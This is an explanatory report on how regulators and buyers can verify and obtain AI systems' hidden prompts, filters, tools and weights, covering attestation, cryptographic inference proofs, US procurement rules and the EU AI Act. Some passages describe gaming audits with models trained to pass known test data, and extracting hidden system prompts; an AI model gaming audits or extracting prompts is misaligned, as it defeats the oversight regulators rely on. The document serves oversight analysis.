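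The systems also differ in what they prove. A Sable proof covers every word of a reply, the random choices behind it and the point where it stops. FlashProve does not check the random choices, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof remains valid for the shorter text. But FlashProve hides the model's weights, whereas Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them completely, and therefore recommends Sable for open models. Sable's proofs are also large, at about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

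To avoid rounding differences, both systems replace the original model with a somewhat different one that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's version of Maverick did so at 91% to 93%. On two standard benchmarks, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. A regulator relying on such a proof should still ask evaluators to test the whole-number version, since that is what customers would get.

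*FlashProve-Next* avoids the substitution by limiting how much rounding is acceptable at each operation, so the provider can keep its normal serving software. In about 3.8 million checks across five models, it never rejected honest computation. It is also designed to cover a hidden system prompt and the model's reasoning budget without revealing the prompt. The software firm could then prove to the bank that the assessed prompt was in force while keeping its wording private.

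A faster option is to check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers behind an answer. The verifier picks one number in the output and follows a random path back to the input, recomputing each number on the way from the true weights. Checking isolated numbers did not work, because differences between models tended to appear only in the later layers. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the method mainly detects models that behave very differently from the promised one, and it reveals some of the model's internal values. It would suit a regulator that checks often and can fine a provider it catches.

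### What a valid attestation leaves open

If every hash matches, the regulator knows that the assistant has the assessed components, but must still rely on the assessment to judge their quality. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can train a model that passes the audit but performs badly on fresh data. This is possible even with cryptographic proof that the audited and deployed models are the same.

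The evidence also covers only the measured machine. If the assistant searches the web, an attestation can show which text came back and that the model used it, but not that the text was true. If the assistant requests recent charges from the bank's account server, an attestation can't show that the list it receives is complete. A signed record can show that the assistant called the refund tool, but the bank has to check its ledger to see whether the money moved. No hash shows what staff do with the cases the assistant passes to them.

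Attestation requires trusting the chip maker's hardware, and that trust is harder to justify in regulation than in most other uses. TEEs usually protect a customer's data on a cloud company's machines, and the cloud company has little reason to attack its own hardware. A regulator, however, may be checking a firm that has physical access to the machine and something to hide. PAL*M's security analysis excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to trust, though a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights.

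Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker, but they still depend on correct software. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but has only tested the programs that implement the protocol.

### Who keeps the reference values

Every check described here compares a hash from the live system with one from a list, so whoever controls the list decides what passes. If the software firm kept the list, it could change the prompt, add the new hash and pass every inspection. For a regulator to rely on the comparison, the assessor should record the hashes during the assessment, sign them and store them with the regulator or in a public log like Apple's, where the firm can't alter them.

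No single party could supply all the values. Intel and NVIDIA would provide those for their own firmware and security software, and the bank would have to vouch for its fee schedule. Nobody can tell what a program does from its hash alone, so someone independent would have to read the server software's source code, build the program from it and confirm that the build's hash matches the one on the list. Schnabl and colleagues publish their build steps so that anyone can repeat them.

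The weights are the hardest item to verify if the model is closed. An evaluator who tested the model through an API never had the weights, so they could not record a hash. The model provider could supply one, but the regulator would have to trust the provider that it belongs to the tested model. Running the evaluation inside a TEE, as in *Attestable Audits*, would solve this. So would publishing a commitment to the weights and proving that each test answer came from them. The software firm could do neither without the model provider's cooperation. Some proposals for the most demanding audits of frontier developers would need tools of this kind.

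Someone also has to keep the list of approved versions current. A strict check of the serving software would have failed in February when OpenAI sped up GPT-5.2 without changing its weights. The assessor could approve several versions in advance, or allow minor updates after a brief review. Too strict a rule would raise constant alarms over harmless changes, but a looser one would let the firm judge which changes are minor, and the firm might well count a one-word change as minor.

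## US federal purchasing: asking vendors for their instructions

A buyer can ask how a system is set up before signing a contract, and can refuse to pay if the vendor won't answer. The US federal government has begun to do this with language models. As a customer, it is in the position of a bank rather than a financial regulator, and it can require by contract what would otherwise take a law.

The policy began with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements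 or can readily find out about them.

Because of that exception, a vendor can comply by being open about ideological judgements, which it can show by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The "or" means that a vendor could hand over evaluations and keep its prompt secret. The order also tells officials to avoid requiring weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

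### What agencies must request and what they may request

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model:

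- an acceptable use policy;
- a model card, system card or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

This list does not include the system prompt. A card could include it, but Neumann and colleagues note that cards usually don't. If a federal agency bought something like the refund assistant, the minimum could include a good description of the model but no description of the software firm's instructions.

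An agency may ask for more if its planned use of the model calls for it, and Vought suggests that agencies may need extra documentation for public-facing models. These additional requests fall into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what an agency may request | Where system prompts appear |
|---|---|---|
| Training activities | Steps that affect factual accuracy; types of output that filters restrict; changes made to comply with foreign regulation | Prompts that guide the model's answers, especially when information is incomplete or contradictory |
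| Model evaluations | Methods and results of bias tests; scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions | Nowhere |
| Enterprise-level controls | Tools for comparing outputs; features that make the model cite its sources | Instructions that a customer can add to the existing ones |
| Third-party modifications | Filters, classifiers and further training that a vendor adds to another company's model | The vendor's own prompt |

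Everything in the table is optional, so a vendor may never have to disclose its prompt. The memorandum also lists prompts under training, so an official could mistake them for a record of how the developer built the model and not realize that they may have changed recently.

Neumann and colleagues point to the gap under model evaluations, which they read as a sign that OMB assumed inspecting a prompt's wording would be enough. An agency could receive the prompt and a set of test scores without learning whether the vendor ran the tests with that prompt.

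The memorandum has no category for the documents a system searches or the actions it can take. That is understandable in a policy about political bias, but an agency could comply fully without learning a refund tool's spending limit.

Agencies often buy models through resellers or from companies that build them into larger products. Vought acknowledges that what an agency can learn then depends on whether the original developer will cooperate. In the refund example, the software firm could hand over its own prompt, but not the model provider's rules if it had never seen them.

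In the memorandum, Vought tells agencies to make compliance with the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The rules do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

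### From memorandum to contract

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, supplied a clause for their contracts. Whenever the department asks, the clause requires the contractor to provide enough information to describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. Vendors could otherwise decline to give this information. Because a description is less than the full text, a contractor could argue that a summary is enough.

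The contractor must also give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content-moderation settings if the changes are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the outputs. This list does not mention system prompts, so a contractor might be able to rewrite its prompt without notice unless the new wording counted as a safety policy.

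Other parts of the clause would help the department check for itself. The contractor must provide features for logging and auditing interactions, and must verify each year that the system still complies. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, which could bring in a model provider that has no direct contract with the department. It does not apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

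The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, first proposed more ambitious terms and then cut them back. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a system to report which model handled a request and why, and how it retrieved documents, with links and relevant extracts. Contractors would have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days to try a major new version of a model alongside the old one, and 15 days for a minor version.

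The draft's most useful provision for assurance would have let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users" at any time. Contractors would have had to provide tools to run these tests automatically on the live system, and the government could have kept its questions secret. This would have avoided two of the problems that outside testers face, because the agency would have tested the configuration its own staff used, and the contractor could not have prepared for the questions.

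Companies objected to much of the draft. A revised version in June added a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued its final wording in the autumn, effective 19 October, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone from the policy. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government kept the right to run automated assessments and can suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failures, the contractor's share of the cost of removing the model cannot exceed 25% of the value of the affected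 order.

The final clause also requires the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how a model is configured and deployed, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes the model's outputs less truthful.

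The seven-day rule relies on the contractor to recognise a harmful change. If the software firm changed "duplicate" to "disputed" in the refund assistant's prompt, it might think the edit helped customers and not report it. A firm also can't report harm it hasn't noticed. In 2025, for example, Anthropic was slow to discover faults in its own service. The government's own tests are therefore the more dependable protection, provided agencies run them often enough and include questions that the change would affect.

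### Whether a prompt shows how a system will behave

All these terms are based on the assumption that an agency learns something useful by reading a prompt. Neumann and colleagues examined that assumption by searching an academic database for work on system-level instructions from 2022 to 2025. They found 923 records, read 373 papers in full and kept the 287 that made a distinct claim about what such instructions can do. They sorted the claims by goal and recorded whether each described the instructions as helping or hindering that goal.

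Six of the eight goals concerned the system's behaviour: aligning it with someone's values, making it easy to control, adapting it to a task, improving its performance, keeping it stable and keeping it secure. The other two concerned how people write prompts and how they audit them. Neumann and colleagues found supportive and critical claims for every goal.

Some papers report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers, while others find models unsafe for certain uses even with explicit safety instructions. According to one paper, developers can govern a model's behaviour "instantly" by editing its prompt, but another describes people who write prompts as "essentially operating blind". Researchers also disagree about whether long, specific prompts work better than short ones. Several papers warn that a prompt's effect varies between models and with small changes in wording, so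 the results of auditing one system may not apply to another. The stress test by Vishwarupe and colleagues fits this pattern.

The review collects claims and does not pool measurements, so it doesn't show how often prompts fail. It also doesn't trace how the claims changed over time, and a weakness found in a 2023 model may have disappeared from current ones. Many of the contradictions may come from differences in models and tasks. Even so, an agency can't tell from a prompt's text whether the model in a particular product will follow it.

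Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control", where policymakers believe they have dealt with a risk because they have read suitable instructions. A vendor can easily add "treat all political parties equally" to its prompt, and the sentence may reassure officials more than it affects the model. The disclosed text may also be only one layer of the prompt stack, and the agency may never see the others.

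The best reply is that disclosure can still show what the vendor wanted and help others test the result. Suppose the software firm had told the assistant to refund duplicate fees only when a customer complained twice. That instruction would be strong evidence of bad intent even if the model often ignored it, whereas a fair-sounding prompt would be much weaker evidence of good intent. The Shanghai court in the AlienChat case could likewise use the developers' changes to system prompts to establish what they had done to the model they bought.

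Neumann and colleagues doubt that readers can reliably infer intent from a prompt. Some prompts, for example, come from automated optimisation and can look unlike anything a person would write, so a strange sentence may have no purpose that anyone could explain. Specific instructions, such as a refund limit, are easier to interpret than general ones such as "be helpful", which don't specify what helping means or who should be helped.

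The case for disclosing prompts for testing is stronger. Someone who knows about the €50 limit can send the assistant claims for €49 and €51 and see whether it applies the rule. A tester posing as a customer would have to discover the limit by trial and error. With the full prompt and access to the model, an agency could also remove one sentence, repeat the test and measure its effect. Uncertainty about the effect of prompts is therefore a good reason to give them to testers. Neumann and colleagues similarly accept disclosure as a starting point for evaluation, but not as a replacement for evidence of behaviour.

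### What vendors can share, and with whom

Vendors' objections to disclosure depend on who would receive the information. A company may reasonably refuse to publish a filter's exact rules but have little reason to withhold them from a regulator that is legally required to keep them confidential. The table suggests how to divide the information among recipients for a product like the refund assistant.

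| Setting | Public | Customer | Regulator | Main objection | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Summary of the main rules | Full text of the system provider's prompt | Full text of every layer | Rivals could copy them and attackers could look for gaps | Numbered summaries, each tied to a hash of the full text |
| Retrieval sources | Kinds of document | List of documents with dates | The list and sample passages | Passages may contain personal data or licensed text | Titles, owners and dates, with redacted samples |
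| Tool permissions | What the system can do without human approval | Every tool and limit | Every tool and limit, with access records | A full list would help attackers choose a target | Publish the kinds of action but not the tool names or exact limits |
| Filters | Categories of blocked content | Categories and error rates | Rules, thresholds and test data | People could use the rules to evade the filter | Publish test results instead of rules |
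| Change logs | Major changes | Every change that could affect the customer's use | The complete record | Entries could reveal unreleased products, unfixed security flaws or people's names | Dated summaries, with a delay for security fixes |

The papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed report high success rates in extracting hidden prompts from many models, though some defences also worked well. A determined attacker may therefore obtain a prompt that the vendor has refused to give its own customer. Vendors can publish the prompts for some products, as xAI has done for Grok, but the bank would have good reason not to publish its exact refund limit, because fraudsters would then know to claim €49.

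A numbered summary could record that version 14 of the prompt raised the automatic refund limit and changed nothing else. The software firm would write the summary and could leave something out. If the firm also published a commitment to the full text (a hash with a secret random value mixed in), the regulator could later demand the text and confirm that the firm had not substituted another. This would not confirm that the assistant had used the text.

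Some customers may already have the right to see the prompt. GSA's March draft counted system prompts created for the government as government data, which the government would own. A similar term in the bank's contract with the software firm would give the bank the prompt for its own assistant, but no claim to the model provider's rules.

Retrieval raises a greater privacy problem, because an index that includes old refund letters contains customers' names and account details. A regulator could start with the list of documents and ask for passages only where an answer looked wrong. The links and extracts in GSA's March draft would have worked similarly, providing evidence for particular answers without a copy of the whole index. The bank is a better source than the software firm for tool permissions, because the bank grants access to its accounts and can read its own access records.

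The memorandum calls for vendors to disclose only the types of output that their filters restrict. An agency would learn that a product blocks, say, abusive content, but not how much of it gets through or how many harmless messages the filter stops. A vendor could report both rates without revealing the filter's rules, and an agency could check the rates with its own examples.

Change logs put dates on the other disclosures, which matters because an undated prompt can easily mislead. Neumann and colleagues recommend keeping versions of prompts and recording the reasons for changes, and they find this requirement missing from both the US rules and the EU's Code of Practice. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans similar controls on its own models, prompts and data sets in a trial of language models that assess bids for government contracts, so that it can document how each panel reached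 its results.

An AI bill of materials could combine several of these disclosures in one machine-readable list of a product's components, including models and their versions, data sets, code libraries and outside services. It extends the software bill of materials, which the US government has promoted since 2021 so that customers can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The bank might learn from such a list that a second filter, sold as independent, runs on the same model as the assistant.

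A list of components includes little information about how the system behaves. It might identify the prompt only by a version number, so the bank would know that the text had changed but not that "duplicate" had become "disputed". Because the supplier compiles the list, the bank would also need another way to check that it matched the live system.

US medical-device regulation lets a supplier disclose information to the regulator without sharing it with its own customer. A device maker may depend on another company's coating or software component whose details are a trade secret. The supplier can put those details in a device master file at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and give the device maker a letter that allows the FDA to consult the file. The FDA reads the file when it reviews the device, and the device maker never has to see it. The FDA approves only the device, not the file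 itself.

That arrangement would suit hidden prompts quite well. The model provider could file its rules and filters with the financial regulator, and the software firm could file its prompt. The regulator could then read both layers together and notice that a provider rule contradicts the bank's refund policy, a conflict that neither the bank nor the software firm could see alone. A trade-secret exception like the one in GSA's June draft would prevent this by leaving the information with the vendor.

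However, a master file works best for things that seldom change, such as a coating that may stay the same for years. A model provider can change its prompt several times in a month, so the regulator would need a rule for which changes required a new filing, staff who could judge them, and a way to check that the live service matched the file. It would also need an opportunity to review the product, which a financial regulator may not have if banks can launch assistants without its permission.

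### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A vendor that discloses its settings can usually still change them. This became a national security issue in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over military use of Claude. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances that its AI would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions.

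On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

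In the case before the federal appeals court in Washington, the government relied on a 2018 procurement law that *Notice & Comment*, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes as rarely used. The judges upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

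That argument is about what Anthropic could do and is not evidence that it had tampered with a model in government use. Any provider that hosts its own models could do something similar, so the government's concern presumably also rested on its disagreement with Anthropic about how the military may use AI.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California took a very different view of the parallel designation, finding in August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court described the official record behind the government's actions as "slim".

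At the May hearing in the Washington case, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to consider less intrusive measures and that, if a model does not meet the government's needs, the government "can just not buy it" (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). This is a strong argument against the ban on unrelated business, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to use. It is weaker when an agency has already built the model into its work, because the agency depends on the vendor until it has a replacement. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

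GSA's March draft contract terms would have barred a system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor might therefore have had to remove refusals caused by prompts or filters but not those caused by training. An agency would have struggled to enforce this distinction from outside, because it can seldom tell what caused a refusal.

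Disclosure would not have resolved the Pentagon's concern either, since a vendor can change its prompt after disclosing it. Advance notice depends on the vendor keeping its word, which the government said it could not rely on. A buyer with that worry would need control over updates. It could run the model on its own machines, check the hashes of the weights and prompts, and allow no change until its own staff had tested it. The vendor could then no longer alter the running system on its own, though the buyer would still depend on whatever the vendor had trained into the model before delivery.

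## The EU AI Act: separate duties for models and systems

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product. It applies to private supply chains too, whereas a federal agency can set terms only for vendors that want its business. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the text in force since 27 July.

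The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the most demanding duties for systems, which apply to those classed as "high-risk", have not started. They begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, 16 months later than originally planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, a 12-month delay. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

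### Who owes what

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many kinds of product. It does not define a system prompt, a retrieval index or a configuration. In the banking example, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the bank is the deployer.

Most of the Act's duties for systems would not apply to the refund assistant, because handling refunds is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include selecting job applicants, pricing life and health insurance, and evaluating people's creditworthiness. If the software firm also sold the bank a version that assesses whether customers should get a loan, both companies would have far more duties.

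| Party | Refund assistant | Credit-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Documents the model for regulators and for the software firm; also evaluates it for systemic risk if it is among the most capable | The same, plus a written agreement with the software firm |
| Software firm | Makes sure customers know they are dealing with AI; marks generated text as artificial | The same, plus risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the bank, a conformity assessment and registration |
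| Bank | Helps its staff to understand AI | The same, plus human oversight, monitoring, log-keeping and explanations for customers |

The Act therefore does not require anyone to record the refund assistant's prompt, the documents in its index or its limit on automatic refunds. Banking and consumer law may require some of these records.

The bank could also become a provider without intending to. If it began using the refund assistant to decide who could borrow, perhaps by changing the prompt and connecting the assistant to loan applications, Article 25 would treat the bank as the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm would then have to supply documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But a sentence in the firm's terms clearly specifying that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system would remove that obligation, and could leave the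 bank with a provider's duties and little of the information it needed to meet them.

### What each company passes on

Under Article 53, a model provider must give the companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and must keep that information up to date. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, how the model works with outside software, its size and architecture, the maximum length of its inputs, and where its training data came from.

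Annex XII does not mention the model provider's system prompt, filters or routing. It also leaves out evaluation results, even though Article 53 requires the provider to document them for regulators. Providers of the most capable models must prepare a fuller file for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on models. Where applicable, that file explains how the software components around the model fit together, which could well include filters and routing. The software firm has no express right to see this file, and the provider can withhold trade secrets from the documentation it gives the firm.

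For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the system provider and each supplier of a model, tool, service or other component. In the credit-scoring version, this would apply to the model provider and any company that supplied the document search. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the software firm needs to comply. It could require the model provider to give notice before changing a filter, but the Act leaves such terms to the two companies. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms.

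A small software firm may have little bargaining power with a large model provider. The July amendment may help because it made breaches of the Article 25 duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The software firm must then prepare technical documentation for regulators (Article 11 and Annex IV) and instructions for the bank (Article 13). The table shows how fully these documents and the model provider's would cover the settings of the credit-scoring version.

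| Setting | Model provider to software firm | Software firm's file for regulators | Software firm's instructions to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Covered: architecture, size, input limits, training data | Covered: use of other companies' pre-trained systems | Covered in part: accuracy and known limitations |
| Model provider's prompt, filters and routing | Missing | Implied, as far as the firm knows them | Missing |
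| Software firm's prompt | Not applicable | Implied by the system's "general logic" and key design choices | Missing |
| Retrieval | Not applicable | Implied by the system's architecture and input specifications | Implied by input specifications, "when appropriate" |
| Tools | Covered in general terms | Covered: connections to outside software; limits on actions only implied | Implied by the human oversight measures |
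| Changes | Covered for the listed items | Covered: planned changes and "relevant changes" by the software firm | Planned changes only |

A careful software firm would probably put its full prompt in the file for regulators, because it could hardly explain the system's logic without it, but a less careful firm could instead write a paragraph saying that the system weighs income against debts. The entry on changes covers only those that the system provider makes, so if the model provider altered a filter, the software firm's record of changes could stay blank.

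The bank would learn how accurate the system was in tests and what its staff should watch for, but it might not see any of the prompt. Under Article 86, the bank would still have to give a rejected applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision.

The bank has its own duty, which seems to extend to retrieval. Article 26 requires deployers to make sure the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act defines input data as data a system receives or acquires directly and uses to produce its output. A passage from the bank's lending policy fits that definition, so the bank could be responsible for an outdated policy in the index even though the software firm built the search.

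The software firm also has to register the credit-scoring version in a public EU database, with its instructions for use and a concise description of its operating logic. A rejected applicant could read both, but neither has to include the prompt.

### Logs

Logs could connect a particular decision to the configuration that produced it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks or a major modification. For remote biometric identification, it lists what the logs must contain, such as the database searched. It has no such list for credit scoring, so the software firm would have to decide whether to record the prompt version, the passages retrieved and the name of the model used.

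The software firm and the bank must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The bank must store its logs with the records it keeps under financial services law, which may require a longer period. The software firm must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If an applicant challenged a refusal a year later, the regulator might find a complete description of the system's design but no log from the software firm showing which prompt was running on the day of the refusal.

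Article 73 of the Act gives some protection against losing evidence after a serious incident. The provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. For example, if the credit-scoring version had been unlawfully rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, the software firm could not rewrite the prompt as part of its investigation without first telling the authorities. Once it had told them, this rule would no longer prevent the change.

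### When the prompt changes

Suppose the credit-scoring prompt tells the model to count half of any income from temporary work, and the software firm changes "half" to "none". Some applicants would no longer qualify for a loan. The firm would need a new conformity assessment if the edit were a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This edit could affect accuracy and fairness, so it would probably be a substantial modification unless the firm had planned for it.

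The firm has some freedom in how narrowly it describes the changes it plans. It might state in advance that it may count between 40% and 60% of temporary income, provided it repeats the same tests after each change. That would be a sensible way to avoid a full assessment for every small adjustment. But it might instead state only that it may revise the prompt to improve accuracy, which could cover almost any edit.

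No outsider would have to approve that plan before the product went on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently examine only biometric systems. For credit scoring, the software firm checks its own quality management and documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

Firms also lack an agreed set of checks. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* by linking each of the Act's requirements to specific checks on data, models, company processes or the final product. Of the 14 checks they list for human oversight and technical robustness, only one concerns the model alone: whether its confidence scores match its performance. Most of the others cover the finished product or the company's procedures, such as whether a person can take control and whether someone has attacked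 the system to find its weaknesses. A model provider's test report would therefore contain little of the evidence the software firm needs on these two requirements.

A transitional rule gives firms another reason to treat prompt changes as minor. According to the Act's preamble, the high-risk duties will not apply to a type of system that is already lawfully on the market when they begin, as long as its design stays the same. If the software firm sold the credit-scoring version to one bank in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to others without meeting the new duties. Any significant change to the design would end the exemption. This rule will be harder to apply to an online service whose prompt changes every week than to a machine that leaves the factory in a fixed form. The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and their treatment of prompts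 could determine how many systems remain exempt.

### System prompts in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that model providers can follow to show that they meet their duties, deals with prompts more directly than the Act does. For the most capable models, the Code includes the system prompt in the model specification, which describes how the provider intends the model to behave. Evaluators receive that specification. The US purchasing rules do not link prompts to tests in this way.

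The Code is weaker on what happens after an evaluation. As Neumann and colleagues found in the review discussed earlier, it does not require providers to keep a history of prompt versions. It also does not specifically require a new test when a provider edits the prompt. Even if an evaluator tests the right prompt, the AI Office could therefore have trouble establishing when the provider replaced it.

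The Code is also for model providers, so it does not cover the prompt that the software firm writes. The model provider's prompt may not apply to the bank's assistant either. Anthropic's published prompts, for example, apply only to its own apps.

Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies, and the July amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. A provider that rejects the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

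### Who can inspect

The national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services. The regulator in the banking example could therefore use Articles 21 and 74 to obtain the software firm's documentation, logs, and training and testing data for the credit-scoring version, through remote access if necessary. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential. The firm could face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading information.

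To get source code, the regulator must show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have failed to settle the matter. The Act does not specify whether a system prompt is documentation or source code. A prompt is ordinary text, but it controls how software behaves, so a firm that wanted to delay an inspection could call it source code and argue that the regulator must try those tests and checks first. The regulator's best reply would be that Article 21 entitles it to all the information necessary to demonstrate compliance, whatever its form.

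The regulator could verify the documents by inspecting the firm's premises and comparing the prompt in the file with the one on the production server. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask the regulator to organise technical tests of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law.

These rights of access to documentation, logs and source code apply only to high-risk systems. To inspect the refund assistant in the same way, the regulator would have to look for powers in banking or consumer law.

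Only the AI Office enforces the duties of model providers. If the financial regulator could not finish its investigation without information about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office would then have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant. Because the AI Office would choose what to send, the regulator might have to know which filter or hidden instruction it was looking for before it could ask a useful question.

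The AI Office can request any document or information it needs to assess whether a model provider complies. If that information is not enough, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an API or more direct access, including to source code. It can also request that the provider take safety measures or withdraw the model from the market. The AI Office has had these powers since 2 August 2026. They cover only the model, not the software firm's prompt, documents or tools.

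### One company for both

Many widely used AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude, come from the company that trained the model. The original Act gave the AI Office powers to supervise such products, and the July amendment made it the only authority that does so. The amendment also extended the rule to products whose model and system come from different companies in the same group, and to AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and those that banks themselves provide for their financial services.

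If the model provider sold the refund assistant directly to the bank, the AI Office could get the prompts, filters and test results from one company. It can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and retain all the data and documents needed for an investigation. A retention order would help preserve a configuration before the company replaced it. If the company refused to comply with a formal decision, the AI Office could impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

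These powers became available on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Until the high-risk duties start, the AI Office can use them mainly to enforce the Act's transparency rules and its bans, including the ban on nudification.

Grok would come under the AI Office both inside X and as a standalone app. But the European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that information obtained under the Digital Services Act may be used to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. The Commission might therefore learn from its existing inquiry how X had set up Grok's filters, then have to request the same records again for a case under the AI Act.

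Making one company responsible can also split supervision between regulators. If the model provider sold the credit-scoring version directly to the bank, the AI Office would supervise the provider and the national financial regulator would supervise the bank. If the financial regulator suspected a fault in the product, it could ask the AI Office to assess it, but the AI Office would have up to four months to decide whether to act.

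### Whether dividing the duties works

The main argument for separate duties is that each company answers for what it controls. Only the model provider can describe how its model was trained, and the software firm is the only one that knows every version of its prompt. Requiring the model provider to assess every possible product would raise the problem that McDermid and colleagues found with electric motors, whose makers cannot foresee every vehicle that will use them. Separate duties are also efficient, because a model provider can document a model once for all the companies that build on it.

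If a system is high-risk, the Act makes someone responsible for all of it. The software firm accepts that responsibility, including for parts it bought from others, when it signs the declaration that the credit-scoring version complies. It also has to test the system, and a good test can reveal a conflict between components even if the firm can't see the cause.

The main argument against the split is that the company responsible for the whole system may be unable to see parts of it, such as the model provider's instructions. The software firm might tell the model to explain each loan refusal in detail, while the model provider confidentially instructs it to avoid personal financial advice. Applicants might then get vague explanations, even though both companies kept accurate records of their own instructions.

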